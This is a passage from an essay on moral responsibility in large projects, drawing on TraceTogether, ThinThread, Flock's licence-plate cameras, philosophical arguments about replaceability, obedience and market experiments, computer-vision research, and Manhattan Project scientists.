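Something similar happened in Singapore, where the government launched a contact-tracing app called TraceTogether in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby and stored the encrypted record on the phone for 25 days. If a user tested positive for COVID-19, the health ministry collected the record and traced the people who might have caught it. On 5 June, the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised Parliament that "This data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). He repeated this three days later at a briefing about a wearable version for people without suitable phones. By then, about 1.8 million residents, just under a third of the population, had downloaded the app, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore to give out coronavirus tracing devices called TraceTogether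 Tokens*.

In January 2021, an MP asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, replied on 4 January that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). Section 20 of the code lets the police order people to produce data, whatever technology is involved, and nobody had exempted the app. Its developers had published the source code, encrypted the records and avoided collecting locations, but none of this limited what the police could order a person to hand over.

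Balakrishnan told Parliament the next day, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). By then 78 per cent of residents were taking part, which he took partly as a sign of confidence in the government's commitment to protect the data. For seven months that commitment had included a promise with no basis in law. An MP from the opposition Workers' Party asked why nobody else in government had corrected it in that time (Workers' Party, 2021). Balakrishnan may well have forgotten the code, but it is harder to believe that the whole government had.

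Tan told Parliament in his speech of 2 February, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), that the police had asked for the data only once, over a murder in May 2020. The request produced nothing useful because the suspect hadn't installed the app. Even so, Fortune (2021) reported that public support fell, and that the government issued a rare apology but put police access into law rather than give it up.

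The resulting law allowed the police to use contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape, and only Parliament could add to the list. The government announced it on 8 January in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a notice on the website of Singapore's digital ministry, and Parliament passed it in February. A police inspector or more senior officer had to make each request, and the criminal investigation department had to approve it. It was a crime for an official to use the data to investigate a lesser offence. Some MPs wanted to add offences such as molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help solve those cases, but refused to add them.

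The law gave the police much less access to the data than they already had under the Criminal Procedure Code, but Balakrishnan had promised in June that they would have none. The Workers' Party MP supported the bill but noted that Australia had barred its police from such data. Other developers designed contact tracing to prevent reuse.

The 2021 law also required officials to stop collecting data and delete what they had once a minister decided that the country no longer needed digital contact tracing. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reports that by 1 February 2024 they had done so for both the app and a related check-in system, and had dismantled the servers. The police kept the data from the May 2020 murder indefinitely, in case someone later challenges the verdict or sentence. So police use of TraceTogether never became routine. It helped that the disclosure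 came early, after one fruitless request and before any police unit depended on the data.

### Encryption at the National Security Agency

Singapore's safeguard was a promise, and an older law overrode it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a safeguard built into the software of a system called ThinThread. A team under the mathematician William Binney developed the system before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to sort through huge amounts of phone and internet traffic. It was so effective that it also picked up many Americans, whom the agency could not legally monitor without a warrant. Computer Weekly reports that Binney's solution was to encrypt Americans' identities automatically. Analysts could still see patterns, but would need a warrant to learn who was involved.

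ThinThread never went into full use. Binney says that after the attacks the NSA used parts of it in a secret domestic surveillance programme and removed the protections. "It was my brainchild," he told The New Yorker in 2011, in an interview quoted in *NSA Twice Chose to Forgo Privacy Protections in Domestic Data Mining Programs* (2011), from the national-security blog emptywheel. Binney was never cleared for the new programme, so his account of what was inside it is second-hand, from members of his team who were cleared. WNYC's *'Frontline' Doc Explores How Sept. 11 Created Today's NSA* reports that he left the NSA in 2001, partly because he thought the programme was unconstitutional.

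Other people support part of this account. In May 2006 Siobhan Gorman of the Baltimore Sun quoted unnamed intelligence officials who said the NSA had rejected the encryption as unnecessary, because the president's authorisation didn't require it to protect identities. One former senior official said the encryption was perhaps harder to implement. Two others said it would have been simple, and one of them thought it would have taken minutes. Diane Roark, who had worked for the House intelligence committee, recalled asking the agency's director, Michael Hayden, why he had left the protections out. She says he answered, "We didn't need them. We had the power," but nobody else has vouched for those words.

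These sources may not be independent. Prosecutors alleged that Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had complained about the agency along with Binney's group, was a source for Gorman in the same period. An article in The Intercept also reports that parts of ThinThread went into the Stellar Wind surveillance programme without the privacy protections. It adds that nobody has settled whether ThinThread was better than Trailblazer, the rival project the NSA preferred. The agency probably had a way to hide Americans' identities and chose not to use it. Binney's stronger claim, that the programme was his own system with the protections removed, depends much more on accounts from him and his colleagues.

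If the officials' account is right, the encryption existed to satisfy a legal rule, and the agency had no reason to keep it once the president set that rule aside. The owner of a system can usually switch off a safeguard they control. Emptywheel finds the same choice in Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining programme. The government kept the programme's tools but dropped its privacy research.

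### Licence plates and deportation

Flock Safety, an American company that sells automated licence-plate readers, is a clear current example. Techdirt's *Flock stories*, which are hostile to the company, describe how it sold cameras first to wealthy neighbourhoods and then to police departments, promising that they would catch car thieves, wanted criminals and sex offenders. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software checks the plates against "hotlists" of vehicles that the police want. Flock also stores the photographs in a database on its servers. A police department can share its records with departments elsewhere, and an officer in one state can then use a feature called National Lookup to search for a car across the country.

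This sharing allowed local officers to run national searches on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, the news site 404 Media reported in May 2025. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (2025) that this shouldn't have surprised anyone. The ACLU's Californian branch had shown in 2019 that ICE was using a plate database run by Flock's competitor Motorola. ICE already wanted such data, and Flock's customers had now paid for far more of it.

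ICE agents don't need their own Flock accounts if a police officer will run searches for them. The conservative Washington Examiner describes this practice much as the ACLU does, though more favourably. Its article by Anna Giaritelli (2026), *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool*, reported that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE and that their help can include Flock data. Not all of them use Flock, so the number that search it for ICE is smaller. Dave Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, warned that police could also use a hotlist to look for immigrants driving past the cameras, without anyone typing in a search.

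Flock says it doesn't work with ICE. A spokesperson, Courtney Terlecki, told The Atlantic in November 2026 that Flock is the only major company of its kind without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, to which ICE belongs. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that ICE can get searches through police departments that have contracts with Flock. Techdirt reported in February 2026 that police officers had criticised Flock for giving federal agencies access.

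Flock has tried to restrict searches that mention terms like "immigration". In *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026), Chad Marlow of the ACLU says that officers have to give a reason for each search, and that some have typed "investigation", "hehehe" or "LOL". A word filter stops only officers who admit what they are doing. By the measure used for the town's cameras, a search still costs about a dollar. Singapore's police would have needed an inspector, another department's approval and a serious offence.

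The scale of the practice is uncertain. Marlow speaks of thousands of lookups for ICE on a network that now has well over 100,000 cameras. Wilkins says ICE's use is rising but gives no monthly figures. *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* (Stanley, 2026) reports that police have also used the network for a purpose other than immigration, to try to track a Texas woman who had had an abortion.

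Stanley describes a nationwide rebellion against plate readers, and in June 2026 Techdirt reported that some cities were covering their Flock cameras with rubbish bags. In late October about three dozen members of Congress wrote to ICE's acting director, David Venturella, about the "quiet expansion of a federal surveillance system". DeFlock The USA's *Congress Presses ICE Over Unchecked ALPR Surveillance* (2026) treats the letter as a question about how local data reaches federal agents. ICE was still getting plate-reader searches a month after the letter.

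A town that is unhappy with this can cancel its contract, which is easier than changing the width of a railway's track. Stanley warns that switching companies may not help, because competitors' systems raise the same problems. If the town gives up the cameras altogether, its residents still drive past those in other towns, and officers elsewhere can still look them up. The national database grew out of many councils each deciding only whether to put cameras on its own streets.

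## How many small contributions build what nobody chose

A councillor who voted for one town's number plate cameras could later say that the national database would exist without them, and for almost any town this is true. But every other councillor could say the same, which seems to leave nobody to blame.

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980), he argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually blame whoever is at the top or blame everyone, and Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means. The first makes a minister responsible for a clerk's error that no minister could have known about, while the second treats an official who objected in writing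 as no less guilty than one who said nothing.

Thompson preferred to judge people individually. In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), he holds people responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor careless. An oil executive who should have known that hurried drilling crews tend to skip safety checks cannot plead ignorance just because they did not foresee a particular crew skipping a particular check. By this standard, nobody who sold license plate readers after 2019 could plead ignorance that immigration officers would want the records, because the ACLU had by then shown that ICE was using a competitor's records.

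Some of the blame usually remains unassigned even after everyone has taken their share. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The licence-plate network looks like a case of fragmented responsibility. Councillors are responsible for the cameras, Flock's managers for the national search feature, and a police officer for typing "LOL" as the reason for a search, but nobody decided to build a tracking system for deportation.

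Thompson's remedy is to make named people responsible for finding and fixing faults in the organisation's design before they do harm. If they neglect this, it is clear who is to blame. He admits that these overseers must be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends in it.

### Work in pieces

Managers divide a large project into parts so that people can work on them at the same time, and each person needs to understand only their own part. An engineer might get some aerial videos and be asked to write software that keeps a box around a moving object. The code is much the same whether the object is an antelope or a pick-up truck. The engineer can do the job without knowing who will use the software, so nobody has to hide anything from them.

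Secrecy makes this worse by forbidding people to ask what their work is for. Most of the people who separated uranium at Oak Ridge for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, didn't know what the uranium was for, so they couldn't object. The few who did know were the most committed to the project.

Civilian AI work can become military work after researchers have finished it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in AI, and that researchers often don't realise their work may shape combat. They also warn that military programmes recruit civilian researchers, often without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. One of their examples is a university scientist who finds that a defence-funded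 laboratory has absorbed their programme. The position paper doesn't estimate how many researchers are unaware that their work may have military uses.

### Four hours or eight years

Other people know what they are building and stay anyway. They usually justify this with the replaceability argument, the claim that their refusal would change nothing because someone else would do the work.

Suppose a surveillance project needs 1,000 person-years of work and has 500 engineers, so it takes two years. One engineer leaves at the start, and the company takes three months to find an equally good replacement. The project loses a quarter of a person-year, which the team of 500 makes up in one two-thousandth of a year, so the departure delays the project by about four hours.

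Now suppose all 500 leave and only 100 other people can do the job. The project stops for three months, and the 100 newcomers then take ten years to complete it. The table shows the cases in between, assuming everyone who leaves does so at the start and the work divides evenly among those who remain.

| Engineers who leave | Length of project | Total delay | Delay added by the last person to leave |
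|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | none | none |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 100 | 2 years and 18 days | 18 days | 4 hours |
| 101 | 2 years and 20 days | 20 days | 1½ days |
| 300 | 3 years and 5 months | 17 months | 4 days |
| 500 | 10 years and 3 months | 8 years and 3 months | 37 days |

Each of the 500 could have correctly calculated that leaving alone would delay the project by four hours. Their estimates add up to three months, but if all 500 left, the delay would be 33 times as long. Each estimate depends on replacements being available, and the first 100 people to leave use them up. After that, each departure delays the project more than the one before, because the remaining team is smaller.

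The replaceability argument is therefore partly a claim about a labour market, which people can check. It is strong for an engineer with common skills at a firm with a thousand applicants, but weak for one of the few people who understand a critical component, or for anyone whose colleagues are also thinking of leaving. The example also makes the argument look stronger by assuming that a newcomer is as useful on the first day as the person who left.

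Thompson objects to using the argument as an excuse. If it clears one of a project's 500 engineers, it clears them all, and no one is responsible for the project. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had nobody else been ready to do the same thing. By that test, each engineer's work is a cause of the result. None of them can use the argument to escape blame, though an engineer who accepts this may still wonder whether leaving would do any good.

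### Parfit's moral arithmetic

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of reasoning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics," a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). One mistake is to divide the total by the number of people involved, as when an engineer admits to a five-hundredth of the harm. In Parfit's counterexample, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform provide just enough weight to raise them in a lift. You could join the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. By this reasoning, each of five rescuers saves a fifth of the miners, so you should join and save 20. But the four can save all the miners without you, so if you join them, the ten others die and no more miners are saved.

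Parfit's rule is to compare what happens if you act with what happens if you don't. If saving a hundred people takes all four available rescuers, each one who joins saves a hundred lives, not 25. An engineer the company can't replace may likewise be able to stop the whole project, however many others work on it.

So far the rule seems to support the replaceability argument, which also compares two outcomes. But Parfit thought it was also a mistake to consider only the effects of one's own act. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim, neither shot makes a difference, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did wrong. He argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself.

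Parfit then had to say who belongs to the set, since the victim would also have lived if the two killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. His answer is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This definition is hard to apply to the surveillance project. If the 500 engineers all refuse, the 100 replacements can still finish in ten years, so the smallest group that could prevent the system altogether has 600 members, including 100 who have not yet done anything.

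Ignoring effects because they are tiny is also a mistake. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each used to torture one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of a thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit argues that each torturer acts just as wrongly as before. Similarly, a resignation that delays a system by only four hours can have a large effect for one person's action. If the finished system will harm 1,000 people a year until some fixed date, the delay spares about half a person on average.

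Four years later Parfit withdrew part of this. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, argues that it is enough to ask what each person had reason to expect, so we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does. If people lose nothing by refusing and there is the slightest chance that enough others will refuse too, each person should refuse. If refusing requires a sacrifice and the others will certainly go ahead, a lone refusal may only make things a little worse. People who agree in advance to act together can't use this defence, because each person's agreement makes the others more likely to act.

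The later view gives a less satisfying account of guilt, but it is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave because it focuses on what colleagues are likely to do. An engineer can influence that, for instance by talking to colleagues before resigning or by organising a petition, as Google employees did in 2018 over Project Maven.

### What else a refusal changes

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the replaceability argument in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will if he doesn't. Glover remarks that somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or a gas chamber supervisor, so the same excuse would cover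 those jobs too.

Glover separates this argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which he answers with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, a loss no villager could notice. They still leave with all the food, but now with a clear conscience. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm. Voting is different, because a ballot that doesn't tip the result has no effect on who wins.

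The bandit example doesn't refute the scientist's argument. If a bandit stays at home, the village keeps the hundred beans he would have taken, but if the scientist refuses the job, someone else fills it. Glover also didn't think it helped to ask "What if everyone did that?" The scientist is "taking the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it", and if everyone did that, there would be no more weapons research than before. Answering the question without considering how other people will really behave can be disastrous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed by a neighbour that hadn't.

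Glover was a consequentialist, meaning he judged acts by their results. He conceded that the scientist's argument works if nothing else depends on the choice, but replied that something nearly always does. A scientist who turns the job down can do more useful research, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its social value. Refusing on principle may also make colleagues think less of the field, and it lets the scientist campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite.

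In the surveillance project, these side effects are much larger than the four-hour delay. The engineer who leaves can spend two years of skilled work on something else, but the replacement gives up two years of work for another employer. The net gain depends on how much better the leaver's new work is than the work the replacement gave up.

A refusal can also start what Glover called a spiral, in which the number of people who have already done something affects how many others do it. For example, people desert a currency because others are deserting it. On the project, one engineer's leaving might persuade a second to leave, and then a third. If this continues past the hundredth departure, each resignation delays the project by days instead of hours. Nobody can know beforehand whether a spiral will start, so people easily leave it out of the calculation.

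The British philosopher Bernard Williams tested the same kind of case in 1973 with the story of George, in the extract *Against Utilitarianism* (Williams). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague argues that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly. His argument goes further than replaceability, because it implies that George would do some good by accepting.

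For the surveillance project, this version of the argument depends on how much faster the replacement would work. If the engineer leaves, the project loses a quarter of a person-year of work. If the engineer stays for the full two years and works a tenth more slowly than the replacement would, it loses a fifth of a person-year, so leaving delays the project slightly more. Staying delays it more only if the replacement would be more than a seventh faster than the engineer. Glover also pointed out that working slowly on purpose means deceiving colleagues for years, and he doubted that people could keep such a habit out of the rest of their lives.

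Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge acts by how much total happiness they produce, would find it obvious that George should take the job. He objected that their theory can't account for our special responsibility for what we do ourselves. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that Williams rejected the doctrine of negative responsibility, which makes people answerable for what others do when they could have prevented it. He also thought that Glover's kind of side effect couldn't give a utilitarian reason for George to refuse. Few people would hear of his refusal, and most of those who did would already have made up their minds. Any guilt he felt at accepting would be irrational on the utilitarian's own view.

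Glover largely accepted this for an obscure scientist with a family and no other prospects, who might do better to take the job. He suspected, though, that refusing only to stay blameless is self-indulgent, because it may harm other people. He and Williams disagree about George, whose circumstances are unusual. A well-known researcher, or an engineer with other job offers and already uneasy colleagues, has both Williams's reason to refuse and most of Glover's.

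### What people do when their part is small

In the early 1960s at Yale, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65 per cent) continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes a variation in which another actor, posing as a volunteer, operated the shock machine while the real volunteer did a side task that kept the test going. This time 37 of 40 (92.5 per cent) continued to the end. Milgram compared these volunteers to people who do the paperwork in a destructive bureaucracy.

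The volunteers in this variation had both less power over the outcome and a less unpleasant job, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Some also doubted that the shocks were real. In a 2020 reanalysis of an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Gina Perry and colleagues found that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who didn't. These doubts probably inflate the totals, though they don't obviously explain the difference between the two versions.

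Another of Milgram's variations bears on Glover's point about influence. Two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, one after the other, and left the real volunteer to continue alone. Only 4 of 40 volunteers went on to the maximum shock. The actors' refusals didn't stop the experiment, but most volunteers followed their example.

In an experiment reported in *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants €10 to have a healthy young mouse killed. If they refused the money, the mouse lived. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would otherwise have gassed, and the researchers paid for the survivors to live out their lives. When people decided alone, 46 per cent chose the money. Others traded in a market where a seller held a mouse and a buyer held €20. If the two agreed on a price, they split the money and the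 mouse died. With one buyer and one seller, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. With seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 per cent were.

Only sellers in the larger market can use the replaceability excuse, because a buyer they turn away may buy from someone else. In the two-person market, refusing certainly saves the mouse. Yet the last two figures are almost the same, so something other than replaceability must explain most of the increase. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir argued in 2023 that the cause was repetition. Traders had ten rounds to give in, while people who decided alone had one, and the market effect disappeared once both groups made repeated decisions.

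Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested the effect of shared responsibility more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). A person is pivotal if their own choice decides the outcome. Some participants again chose alone between €10 and the life of one mouse. Others made the choice at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member chose the money, all eight mice died. About 46 per cent of the people deciding alone chose the money, compared with about 59 per cent of those in groups. Participants' beliefs about how likely they were to be pivotal explained much of the difference.

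Most of the extra deaths come from the group rule and would happen even if participants behaved no worse than people deciding alone. If each member of a group has a 46 per cent chance of taking the money, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.54 to the eighth power, or about 0.7 per cent. Eight people deciding alone would kill between three and four mice on average, while eight people in a group would kill nearly all of theirs. Participants who thought their refusal mattered less in a group were right. A group member's refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse, which happens about 1.3 per cent of the time, so on average it saves a tenth of a mouse, compared with one mouse for a person deciding alone.

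### From papers to patents

People who never meet each contribute to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. A university group publishes a method, an engineer at a company cites it in a patent, and another company may sell a product to the police. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced part of this chain in a 2025 *Nature* study. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they analysed more than 19,000 papers from a single long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, Nature Asia (2025) reports. Researchers in the United States and China produced far more of these papers than researchers in any other country.

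The team also read 100 randomly chosen papers and 100 patents in detail, and found that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people. The data might show faces, shoppers, or the homes, streets and offices where people spend their time. Samples of this size have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, too little to change the conclusion that most of the field's work concerns humans.

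This doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the field's work is surveillance, because software that stops a car for a pedestrian also extracts data about a person. The fivefold rise also partly reflects the growth of the conference, which published many more papers of every kind in the 2010s. Companies also patent many things they never make, sometimes only to keep rivals out. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) carefully states that most of the patents "can be used in surveillance technologies". The study shows how the methods could be used and who was interested in using them that way, but not how many cameras run on them.

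The study also found that papers often describe people as "objects", which helps to hide what the research is used for. The word comes from "object detection", the general task of finding things in an image, and its origin is innocent, since the same software can find cars and dogs. But Myra Cheng, one of the authors, told 404 Media in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. A researcher who reads only about objects has less reason to think about the people in the images.

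Joseph Redmon did think about how his work might be used. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he was the main developer of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an object detection system released in 2015. Older systems examined many parts of an image separately, but YOLO processes the whole image in one pass, which makes it fast enough to work on live video. In a 2018 paper on its third version, Redmon wrote that he hoped most people were using computer vision for harmless things, such as counting zebras in a national park. He also wrote that the military was a major funder of the field, and added in a footnote that the Office of Naval Research was one of his own funders.

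In February 2020, in a Twitter discussion about whether researchers should consider the wider effects of their papers, Redmon wrote that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. He said he had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy.

His case supports the replaceability argument about as well as any single case could. In April 2020, two months after the announcement, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues released YOLOv4, which scored about ten points higher than Redmon's last version on a standard accuracy test. Redmon had made this easier by publishing his code for anyone to use, and Bochkovskiy had maintained his own version of it for years. Stopping earlier probably wouldn't have let Redmon prevent fast object detection, since a rival team published a comparable detector, SSD, six months after the first YOLO. His refusal may have influenced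 other researchers, as Glover would have hoped, but nobody has measured whether it did.

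## Why projects outlive the reasons for starting them

Joseph Redmon gave up research he loved because of what other people did with it. People rarely quit large projects this way, even when their own reason for joining has disappeared. In the best-known example, many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and some later tried to explain why they kept going once that fear was gone.

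The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, just after chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission. Leo Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Germany's project had practically stopped by 1942, according to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, but American intelligence didn't learn this until late 1944. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July and dropped another on Hiroshima three weeks later.

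The scientists who designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, did not slow down when the German threat faded. The narrator of the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's documentary *Day After Trinity* says that they began working six-day weeks shortly after the news about Germany.

### The physicist who left

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat thought hard about his reasons before he started working on the atomic bomb, as he describes in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin. Early in 1939 he realised that fission might make a bomb possible, and the idea tormented him for months. He asked his professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on one. Wertenstein said he wouldn't do it himself but refused to advise Rotblat. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat concluded that only the threat of a second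 bomb could stop Hitler from using a first, a reason that would no longer hold if there was no German bomb. He took the proposal to James Chadwick, who ran the Liverpool physics laboratory where he worked.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944. That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was staying. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1980s article, Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. When he told Sherwin the story, he remembered Groves calling this only one of the project's purposes. Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged emails with Rotblat shortly before Rotblat's death, reported in The New York Review of Books that the remark shocked Rotblat but did not make him leave. He decided to leave when Chadwick told him that the Germans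 had no serious bomb project.

Rotblat dated that news to October 1944. Sherwin doubted the date because an Allied mission did not find direct evidence in captured German territory until the end of the year, but Rotblat insisted that other intelligence had come earlier. When he asked to leave, the laboratory's security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that its dates were wrong. They let him leave on condition that he told nobody why, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

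His biographer Andrew Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's published account, though no less noble. Rotblat agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Warsaw, and he told Sherwin that this was partly true. She did not survive the war. Every version of the story ultimately comes from Rotblat, so it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered. But the US Department of Energy's OSTI page *Joseph Rotblat* names him as the only scientist who left wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

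### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked colleagues, before he left and long afterwards, why they had carried on. The most common answer was that they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists at Los Alamos had no moral qualms and left such decisions to others. This is his own impression, drawn partly from people who knew he had left, and it may be unfair to the majority.

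Richard Feynman, a physicist who was in his twenties during the project, gave an answer that isn't on Rotblat's list. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a 1981 interview, he says that he joined because the Germans were a danger, and that it didn't occur to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He called it immoral to have forgotten his reason for joining, and added, "I simply didn't think, okay?" He also said that once people decide to do such a project, they keep trying to succeed. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to this danger with a plan to write down the reasons for joining any major project, and the conditions for leaving it, before starting work.

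Robert Wilson did raise the question at Los Alamos, although Feynman's account might suggest that nobody did. Wilson had been a pacifist before the war and led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat had worked. Early in 1945, probably between January and April, he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the gadget being the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that he would get into trouble with the security staff, but Wilson held the meeting anyway. Oppenheimer attended, and Wilson's estimates of the turnout in different interviews ranged from 20 to 50 people.

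In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, from 1982, Wilson says that Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. The conference to found the United Nations was due to open in San Francisco on 25 April, and Oppenheimer argued that it would be dangerous for countries to plan the peace without knowing that the bomb existed. The scientists feared that the military would keep it secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it, so they agreed to finish it.

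That reason expired too when the delegates in San Francisco signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before the test, but the laboratory carried on as before. The scientists may have thought a late demonstration was better than none, but finishing seems to have mattered more to them than the argument for finishing before the conference.

Wilson regretted staying after Germany surrendered. In the documentary, he says he can't understand why he didn't walk away, and compares himself and his colleagues to automatons. He says leaving "simply was not in the air", and that he knew of nobody who had left or suggested it. But Rotblat, from his own group, had left about four months before the surrender. The security officers' order had evidently worked, since Wilson knew Rotblat had gone but not why. Jonathan Glover's hope that one refusal would encourage others depends on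 people hearing about the refusal.

Work pressure made it harder to think. Wilson remembered working almost every night until he nearly dropped, and then returning at weekends. As the test approached, components kept failing and people became almost hysterical with anxiety, but the date stayed fixed at 16 July. President Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam, in occupied Germany, the next day. Under a deadline like this, everyone faces urgent technical problems, and each can seem more pressing than a question about the whole project.

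Loyalty also mattered. Wilson described a country pulling together in a cause he still thought just, and he admired Oppenheimer so much that he felt bigger in his company. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who met many of the younger staff after the war, said it had been the most marvellous time of their lives. Leaving would have meant losing the friends they had shared it with.

### What the sponsors wanted

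The German threat was never the sponsors' only reason for building the bomb. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) cites the minutes of the Manhattan Project's Military Policy Committee from 5 May 1943, two years before Germany surrendered. Its members thought a concentration of Japanese ships would be the best first target, partly because they considered the Japanese less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that the Allies might use the bomb against Japan. Several historians who studied the records found no sign that anyone had systematically considered using it in Europe.

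On 27 March 1945, the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. By his own record, Groves replied that backing out would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that the work had to go on even though Germany's defeat would end the race. James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state, had another aim. According to Szilard, who met him that spring, Byrnes thought that possessing the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in Eastern Europe.

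The project continued after many of its builders had lost their reason for joining, because the people paying for it still had theirs. Rotblat learned of the sponsors' aims by accident over dinner. Most of his colleagues had no such chance, because the sponsors discussed those aims in secret. The scientists could reconsider their own reasons, but they did so without knowing what the government intended to do with the bomb.

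### Objections from Chicago

More organised opposition came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Its staff had largely solved their main technical problems by 1944, and Byers writes that the pace there was less intense than at Los Alamos. They began to discuss what nuclear weapons would do to the world after the war. The army ordered younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they held seminars anyway. The contrast with Los Alamos fits the idea that deadlines stop people from thinking. But Chicago also had James Franck and Szilard, two older refugee physicists with strong political views, so workload may not explain the whole difference.

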